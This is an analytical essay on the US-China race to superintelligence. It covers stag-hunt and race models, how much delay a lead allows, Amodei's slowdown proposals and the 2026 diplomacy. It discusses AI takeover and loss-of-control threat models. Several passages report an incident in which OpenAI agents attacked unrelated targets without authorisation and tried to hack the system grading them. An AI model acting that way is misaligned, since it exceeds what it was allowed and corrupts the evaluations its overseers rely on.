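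### Losing control of the winning AI

Even if nobody attacks the project and it succeeds, its builders still have to control the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overwhelm every army would threaten its makers' survival if it escaped their control. This follows from the hawks' premise, provided that such an AI would act against human interests. But an AI built slowly would pose the same threat, so this is mainly an argument against building superintelligence at all.

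They also argue that a country is likely to get a decisive lead only if AI improves extremely fast around the level of superintelligence, since otherwise its rivals could keep up or interfere. But such fast improvement would also leave researchers little time to check whether methods that controlled the last system still work on the new one, so winning the race would be most dangerous when it is most valuable.

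This reasoning assumes that safety research will not speed up as much as the rest of AI research. Hawks can reply that AI researchers could work on safety too, and that people learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* answers that if racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of models is available for only half as long, so researchers can do less safety work with it. But if the pace doubles because there are twice as many AI researchers, they could do the same amount of safety work in half the time, as long as the race did not move them to other projects.

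The paper's other answer is more persuasive. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour. These tests are useful only if a developer is willing to stop when a model fails them, and a developer in a race is less willing to.

Nobody knows how likely it is that humans would lose control. In a 2023 survey cited by the triple-risk paper, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though AI could seek power without getting it. The paper also says that some AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, citing sources that include METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such incidents show that current methods of control are unreliable, but not that a superintelligent AI would try to take over.

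Reliable control of AI would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as something about as bad as the death of 100 million people. One is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Engineers can't prevent most of these on their own. Laws and treaties would also be necessary, and a race would use up the time needed to put them in place.

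### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman also worry that advanced AI could concentrate power among a few Americans. Whoever controlled a superintelligent AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as America had over other countries, which they think would make a successful coup far more likely.

Their inference holds only if some of these people are willing to misuse the AI and Congress, the courts and the armed forces are unable to stop them. Designers could try to prevent misuse by having the AI follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But developers would have to choose those principles, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a rushed, secret project could do this in a way the public would accept.

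This danger makes an American victory less valuable, though not necessarily worse than a Chinese one.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Loss of control changes the strategic problem more than the other two dangers do because both countries would suffer from it. But a shared danger does not automatically produce restraint. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. The United States would then build superintelligence despite the danger to everyone. It would hold back only if the chance of China building it fell below 10%.

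Hawks often see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this view with the following table, in which the first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

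If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose that any country that races has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, a disaster with a payoff of −4 for both countries. If America races alone, its payoff falls from 4 to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−4) = 2.4, while China's falls from 0 to −0.8. If both race, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 36%, and each gets about −0.2.

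| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | −0.8, 2.4 |
| America races | 2.4, −0.8 | −0.2, −0.2 |

This game is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The term "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and who will go after a hare if they expect the others to do so. America now does better by holding back if China holds back, and by racing if China races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, but both countries prefer mutual restraint.

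The result depends on how bad losing control would be. If it is worth between −1 and 0, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth between −8 and −1, the game is a stag hunt. If it is worth less than −8, each country should hold back whatever the other does. On the earlier scale, where an American-led world is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, the game is a stag hunt if a Chinese-led world is worth between 0.2 and about 0.67. For someone who values a Chinese-led world at less than 0.2, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, despite the 20% risk.

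The risk also has to fall on a country that races alone. *Against racing to AGI* first applies the risk only when both countries race, lowering that payoff from 2 to 1, which leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. The paper then turns the game into a stag hunt by lowering the payoff for racing alone to 3, on the grounds that the winner might not dominate, and raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, mainly on the grounds that cooperation would reduce several risks. The first of these changes drops one of the hawks' premises, and the second assumes that cooperation would work. Katzke and Futerman have the stronger argument here because they keep the hawks' premises.

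A country in a stag hunt has to decide how much it trusts its rival. In the second table, America should hold back if it thinks China is more than 52% likely to do the same. That threshold would fall to 24% if the disaster were worth −6 and rise to 83% if it were worth −2. So Katzke and Futerman are right that an agreement would not need perfect inspections if both governments greatly feared losing control, but inspections would have to be very good if they feared it only moderately.

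### Formal models of the race

Many later models build on *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

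Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of the same amount. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The follower will overtake if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader cannot choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without being overtaken. At that limit, with a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%, and if *e* is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

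In this model, adding teams increases the danger. So does knowing more about one another's skill, because a team that knows it has a close rival has more reason to cut safety. This counts against Kreps's hope that transparency would help, but it need not apply to inspections, which can reassure a team that a rival has stopped.

In this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. Two states each choose to pause or race. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C* to both states. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is low, small differences in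 capability and effort usually decide who wins. If σ is 0.1 and the states start evenly matched, a state that races while the other pauses increases its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

The paper's formulas give these results for two evenly matched states:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
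| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt. Restraint becomes easier if the winner gains less or if extra effort is less certain to decide the outcome. Takeoff hawks expect the winner to take everything, so the first two rows apply to them. If σ is 0.1 and America knows that China will hold back, America will still race unless a Chinese-led world is worth more than about 0.61 on the earlier scale. Many hawks put the value much lower. Roussel and colleagues themselves think room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

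If one state is ahead, the model can also end with the leader pausing and the follower racing. Suppose that *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower then has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but 38% if it races while the leader pauses. For *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it has little to lose.

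Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would push them towards restraint. Their evidence includes open letters from experts, opinion polls, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. But signing a declaration commits a government to very little, and Trump has since rejected a slowdown. Two of the paper's seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Another author, Dung, co-wrote both *Against racing to AGI* and the triple-risk paper, so the agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it looks.

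Other models give different results. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND take into account each side's beliefs about the costs of AGI and when it will arrive, and their model suggests that countries will continue to have an incentive to speed up. Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) gives more reason for hope, because it finds that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more countries take part, and that cooperation can last under certain conditions. No model can determine whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because the answer depends on how much each government fears losing control and how much it fears its rival.

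### Checking that a rival has stopped

If the race is a stag hunt, each government needs a way to check what the other is doing. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite earlier work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that found arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military technology from civilian technology and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and no industry could depend on superintelligence before it existed.

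Vaynman and Volpe are less optimistic about arms control for AI in general. In their chapter for the RAND and Perry World House volume, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and deeply integrated. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognize.

Both pairs could be right, because Katzke and Futerman want to control only the most advanced projects. But as general-purpose models improve, a company may be able to work towards superintelligence and train its next commercial model in the same data centre, and satellite images cannot show which it is doing. Satellite monitoring would be even less useful if companies learned to train their largest models across many small sites. Katzke and Futerman accept that this would make control harder.

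## Whether the leader can afford to slow down

A country that is ahead in AI can use its lead to slow down and work on safety while its rival catches up. If the United States is six months ahead of China, its companies could stop improving their models for six months and use the time to test them and learn to control them. A larger lead would allow a longer pause, so many people who want America to lead conclude that it makes AI safer. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives them some support, because a team that is further ahead in that model can choose more safety before a rival is able to overtake it.

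But the leader has to be willing to use its lead to slow down, and no single company can make that decision for the whole country. An American company that stopped for six months would probably fall behind its American competitors well before it fell behind a Chinese one. Slowing down as a country therefore requires a law or an agreement among the American companies.

### How much time a lead buys

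If both countries improve at the same pace and the leader then drops to half speed, the leader loses one month of its lead every two months, because it makes one month of progress while the follower makes two. At half speed, a lead of 3 months would last 6 months, a lead of 7 months would last 14, and a lead of 24 months would last 48. In general, a leader that runs at a fraction *f* of its normal speed uses up a lead of *L* months in *L*/(1 − *f*) months.

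These figures make a lead seem to allow more delay than it does. In 48 months at half speed, the leader does 24 months' worth of full-speed work, so it has been delayed by 24 months, not 48. Stopping completely for 24 months would delay it just as much. However the leader spreads its slowdown, the total delay possible before its rival catches up equals its lead.

The leader also has to know how long its lead is. If American companies believed they were 7 months ahead, they might run at half speed for 14 months. If their lead was really only 3 months, they would end up 4 months behind.

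### What it costs to get a lead

Speeding up to gain a lead can use up as much time as the lead provides. Suppose two countries are each 24 months from building AI that nobody yet knows how to control. If one speeds up by a quarter, it gets there after 19.2 months, 4.8 months before its rival. If it then pauses for 4.8 months to work on safety, it resumes at month 24, when it would have arrived without speeding up.

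The leader still benefits, because it spends those 4.8 months studying dangerous AI rather than weaker systems, and safety research on dangerous AI is probably more useful. But the plan works only if the leader stops when it said it would. It also assumes that the rival does not react. If the rival speeds up by an eighth, it reaches dangerous AI after 21.3 months, which leaves the leader only 2.1 months for safety. Both countries then have dangerous AI earlier than either would have if neither had hurried.

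Something similar happens between companies. Anthropic aims to show that careful AI development can succeed commercially, so that other companies copy its safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this works better for the company in front but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race to superintelligence pushes other companies to race too. He thinks the benefit of leading doesn't justify this, since by Amodei's account a company can also set a good example from second place.

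Export controls avoid the cost of hurrying, which is why Amodei prefers them to speeding up.

### When the follower copies the leader

A leader that slows down loses its lead more gradually if the follower depends on its work. Suppose that half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and that this half slows down when the leader does. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower drops to three-quarters of its old speed. The leader then loses one month of lead every four months instead of every two.

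| Lead | Follower works independently | Half of its progress is copied | All of its progress is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months at half speed | 12 months | No limit |
| 7 months | 14 months at half speed | 28 months | No limit |
| 24 months | 48 months at half speed | 96 months | No limit |

Chinese companies copy on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Those figures indicate how hard the companies tried, but not how much of their progress came from copying, which is the number needed for the table. *America First*, an essay on slowing AI, proposes measuring this by estimating how much of each foreign release depends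 on what American models have already made public. If the share is high, an agreement among American companies might slow AI nearly as well as a global one, and much sooner, though the essay says this is speculation.

The share would probably not stay constant either. A follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader, and it may put more people and chips into its own research once it can no longer copy. The last column of the table is therefore too optimistic, and the middle column may be as well.

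In the same example, the leader does even better if it prevents all copying. The follower then has only its own research and advances at half its old pace, so the leader can slow to half speed and keep the same lead. Good security therefore complements a slowdown.

### What safety rules would cost

Much of the argument in Washington has been about rules far milder than a slowdown. In 2025 Scott Alexander estimated on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, how much such rules would reduce the American lead. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. These would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

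Alexander first estimated the cost of testing. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, at about $5 million and $15 million, and assumed testing would cost a company like OpenAI $25 million. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. AI company employees told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and ways to verify the location of chips.

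Alexander credited the United States with ten times as much compute as China. If it could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, the rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times. He thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the rules would set American companies back by three to six days.

Decisions about chips matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling China advanced chips could reduce that to about twice as much. He finds it odd that some people who warn that safety rules will make America lose the race also want to sell China the chips.

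His estimate could be off by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. He also suggests that the rules might help America compete, because SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft. But his estimate covers the cost of paperwork and tests. If rules doubled the cost of training, the same method would give a setback of about four to seven months, which is as long as most estimates of the current lead in models. A rule that makes companies wait directly shortens the lead, even if it costs them little money.

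### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. On 12 September he called for a slowdown. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, notes that the change came after a week in which Anthropic employees had warned that AI was on a path that could end in human extinction.

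Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. He wrote that this progress, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. A swarm of agents had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

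He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. A leader therefore gains the most from using its lead to slow down when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them but cannot yet do irreparable harm.

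His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order and don't require halting the training of new models. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, though some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

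Under the plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the CCP, because if they slow by more, those projects could move ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that Chinese projects would take AI safety risks that American companies are avoiding. He adds that even if nothing went wrong, those projects would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

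The condition is hard to reconcile with the hope for an extra year or two. If America's lead is three to seven months, it can delay by no more than that in total before China catches up, unless China slows down as well. A delay of a year or two would require either an agreement with Beijing or a lead of roughly 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic wants to secure through tighter chip controls. This helps explain why Amodei can call for both slower progress and stricter export controls.

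Amodei came to want a slower pace because he became more convinced that takeoff was beginning, not because he became less worried about China. His case fits Katzke and Futerman's argument that a fast takeoff makes winning both more valuable and more dangerous, so someone who starts to expect one could favor either racing or slowing down. But he is only one person, and an unusual one, since he had worried about losing control of AI for years. A hawk without that worry would have no reason to react as he did.

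### Support and suspicion at home

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the commercial race. Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A common speed limit would help it stay ahead. Self-interest does not fully explain the support for the proposal, though, since Altman and Musk run competing companies and had less to gain from preserving the current ranking.

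Trump replied that whoever wins AI wins. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thought the president's instinct was right. The condition in Amodei's plan is meant to keep a slowdown from helping China, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because a country that slows down by the full amount of its lead ends up level with its rival. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, that country would have given up an advantage that could have won it the race. Amodei's limit is best read as a maximum, and a cautious government would slow down by much less.

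The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. The accord did not slow anyone down, but Amodei later welcomed it because it advocated measures similar to his own first step.

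China's foreign ministry responded with accusations of fear-mongering, and Chinese commentary called the plan containment. The containment charge has some basis. Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States maintains its export controls, so China would be agreeing to slow down while it was behind and had fewer chips. A government that did not share his fear of losing control of AI would see little benefit in agreeing.

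### Doubts about the China premise

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country can lead in benchmark scores, hacking, robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in ordinary institutions, and different countries may lead in each. Like Fearon, Bauschard points out that drones need factories and trained units as well as good software. He would ask whether any supposed lead works outside benchmarks, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will last beyond the next release.

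These questions affect how much America can safely slow down, because that depends on how many months behind a country can safely be. Amodei's condition implicitly sets that number at zero. This is too strict if a few months' advantage in models makes little military difference, since falling briefly behind would only be a setback. But if the advantage could be decisive, the condition is too loose, because even drawing level would be dangerous.

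Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself. He says Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when discussing safety, but treats it as an obedient weapon of the state when discussing China. This is only partly fair, because Amodei also warns that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and he describes military domination as what happens if they don't. Bauschard is more convincing when he warns, as Katzke and Futerman do, that an overwhelming American advantage could provoke China to act first.

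Avi Parrack, of the research group Forethought, accepts that the United States is competing with China but argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that it can slow down without losing its main advantage. He proposes that companies limit research compute while continuing to sell and use AI. He thinks the advantage that matters is America's compute, which is about nine times China's, rather than its few months' lead in research. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many copies of them in its economy and armed forces.

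More compute also speeds up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of ability. If it slowed to half speed, it would still move at 95% of its rival's pace, and a three-month lead would last five years.

If American research were nearly twice as fast, the lead should have grown, but it has shrunk from over a year to a few months, according to estimates that Asia Society cites. Copying could explain this. Parrack himself calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or distil most of it overnight, and wants companies to use a slowdown to improve their security. His argument is much stronger for a country whose companies have already improved it. The argument would also be weaker if China pooled its compute in one project while American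 companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. He discusses both objections.

He adds that going more slowly may lose less time than it appears to, because accidents also cause delays. By the time he wrote, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents might have misbehaved towards them. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems.

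### What the two governments agreed

Amodei's third step depends on governments, which were already talking. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that the United States at first issued no similar statement. By July the two sides were planning talks for September, the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cited Reuters. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington and focused on creating a channel for emergencies.

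The summit, which began on 24 September, produced that channel. The two governments agreed to use it to tell each other about serious AI incidents, and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits by November. They also adopted Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

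On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, in which he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even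 as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

These talks achieved more than Bessent might have suggested in early September, when he said the Chinese would not pause. But neither government promised to slow AI development, and neither gave the other a way to check. Shared testing methods might eventually make such a promise easier to verify. For now, if the US slowed down, it would reduce its lead over China.

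### Two weeks per model

On 30 November Amodei gave specific figures for his proposal. Anthropic would not use a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training it. It would also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For the whole industry, he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). He argued that America has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

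Olle Häggström already thought the September plan was too timid, and he does not think 14 days is a serious offer. He had compared Amodei to a man driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the 50 to 85.

The total delay depends on how many models the waits apply to. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was fully improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, so America would just about stay ahead even with a lead of three months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with older models while they waited. Even so, a law requiring these longer waits might well delay America by more than its present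 lead. It would then meet Amodei's own condition only if chip controls lengthened the lead or Chinese companies waited too.

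## Who holds hawkish views, and whether takeoff beliefs explain them

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect AI to speed up its own development. That expectation led Aschenbrenner to urge America to win the AI race in 2024, but it was also one reason Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026. A forecast about takeoff therefore does not determine whether someone becomes a hawk, though it might make hawkish views much more likely. It might also explain why the US government began to restrict China's access to chips.

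### Belief in takeoff and support for racing

If support for an AI race with China depended only on whether people expect a fast takeoff, the supporters would be the same people who expect one. The table sorts some prominent people by both views. Supporters include anyone who wants America to win the race, because almost nobody openly says they want to go faster than is prudent.

| | Wants America to win an AI race | Opposes an AI race |
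|---|---|---|
| Expects a fast takeoff | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |
| Doubts a fast takeoff | David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan | Paul Triolo |

Aschenbrenner holds both beliefs. He expected armed forces without superintelligence to become "hopelessly outclassed" within years (quoted in Amadori et al.), and he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy to beat China.

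Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Yudkowsky has argued for many years that AI could improve itself very quickly. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so one built in America would be as deadly as one built in China. They want an international ban on building one. They agree with Aschenbrenner about how fast AI could improve, but disagree with him about whether people could control it.

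Sacks rejects the takeoff forecast. In an August 2025 post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they assumed a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He said the leading models instead performed about equally well, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. In the same post, he welcomed the rivalry among five American companies because it "helps America win the AI race", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism about AI could lose America the race, according to Fortune (2026). His evidence showed only that no takeoff had begun by August 2025, and he admitted that this could change. But his support for winning the race never depended on the forecast. One of his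 reasons was that he expected drones and robots to make up the armies of the future.

Krishnan, who called imminent AGI a distraction, told an Axios conference that the race covered chips, models and applications, and that the aim was for most of the world to use American versions of all three. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that people who discuss the race rarely say where the finish line is.

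Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, argues in The Cairo Review that a race will have many losers and no winners. He complains that American policy focuses on a decisive strategic advantage whose timing and implications are speculative, and ignores AI's potential benefits for medicine and climate science. His category in the table fits him less well than it fits the others, because he accepts that AGI now looks achievable much sooner than experts thought five years earlier. He mainly doubts how much the first country to build it would gain.

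Expecting a fast takeoff is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for supporting a race. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast takeoff but want a ban, while Sacks and Krishnan doubt there will be one but want to win the race. The belief could still matter a great deal. For example, if 60% of people who expect a fast takeoff supported a race, compared with 30% of those who doubt it, believers would be twice as likely to support one. A table of a few selected people cannot show the real proportions.

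The table also treats racing as a single question, but some people are hawkish about ordinary AI while being sceptical about racing to superintelligence. One is Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, who told a House committee in June 2025 that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He thought the United States might need a treaty with China, provided that each side could verify what the other was doing. Yet he also wanted America to outcompete China commercially and militarily, and to supply its allies with AI before they had to choose a Chinese alternative.

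### From Oxford to Washington

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* while he directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Jason Matheny studied such threats there before he worked at the National Security Commission on AI and led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET researchers Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports that urged the United States and its allies to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

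The commission reached similar conclusions. Chris McGuire, who led research there, told The Wire China (2025) that his colleagues had noticed "a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain", and that the first Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to use it. The commission recommended export controls on China in a 2021 report to Congress. By then Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and McGuire had all joined the Biden administration. The group had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them.

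CSET and RAND also shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer, which describes these connections, says the foundation is its own main funder too, so it has little obvious reason to exaggerate the foundation's influence.

Triolo adds that the idea of governing AI by controlling compute became popular among researchers who worried about advanced AI in general. He says they were first concerned that anyone might misuse it, then shifted their attention to China in 2021 and 2022. He considers the shift misguided and says its supporters consulted too few people who understood China or the chip industry.

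People who worried about superintelligence had a route into government. But a person can work at CSET, or take a grant from Open Philanthropy, without expecting a fast takeoff. Several of the officials have since explained why they wanted the controls, and their reasons differ.

### Why Biden officials restricted chips

Buchanan said on ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out scaling laws, which describe how AI improves when developers use more computing power. Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic published an influential paper on them in 2020. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released the same year, strengthened his view.

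Buchanan says the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". When officials justified the controls, they talked about nuclear weapons and code-breaking before they considered very powerful AI. Someone can believe in scaling laws, and so expect more chips to produce better models, without expecting AI to start improving itself or whoever leads in AI to dominate the world.

Buchanan seems far from accepting the strongest form of the takeoff argument. He said he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence. His great fear is that America will invent the technology and others will learn to fight with it. He pointed out that the British and French invented the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it at the start of the Second. If he thought a lead in AI was enough for dominance, he would worry less about whether the armed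 forces adopt it.

Chhabra's recollection suggests that the public case for the controls was incomplete. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that language models were a big focus in 2022, but that the use of chips in nuclear modelling was easiest for people to understand. China did use chips for that purpose, though not on a scale that export controls would really affect. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, asked how much "weird sci-fi" possibilities had influenced policy. Chhabra replied with examples of what AI could already do in coding and hacking, so it is unclear from the interview how much the more extreme forecasts mattered. He now works for Anthropic, which campaigns for stricter controls.

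Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security when it issued the rules, gives a conventional military reason for them. He told The Wire China in 2026 that AI would drive future military operations through autonomous weapons, faster command and better logistics, and that the United States wanted to keep its advantage. Estevez, a former defence procurement official, compared access to the best chips with having better radar. He said officials expected as large a gap in AI as they could sustain, but not a huge one. He did not say that the gap might grow later, which is why a takeoff hawk could accept a small one. He expected the benefit of the controls to fade as China learned to make its own chips.

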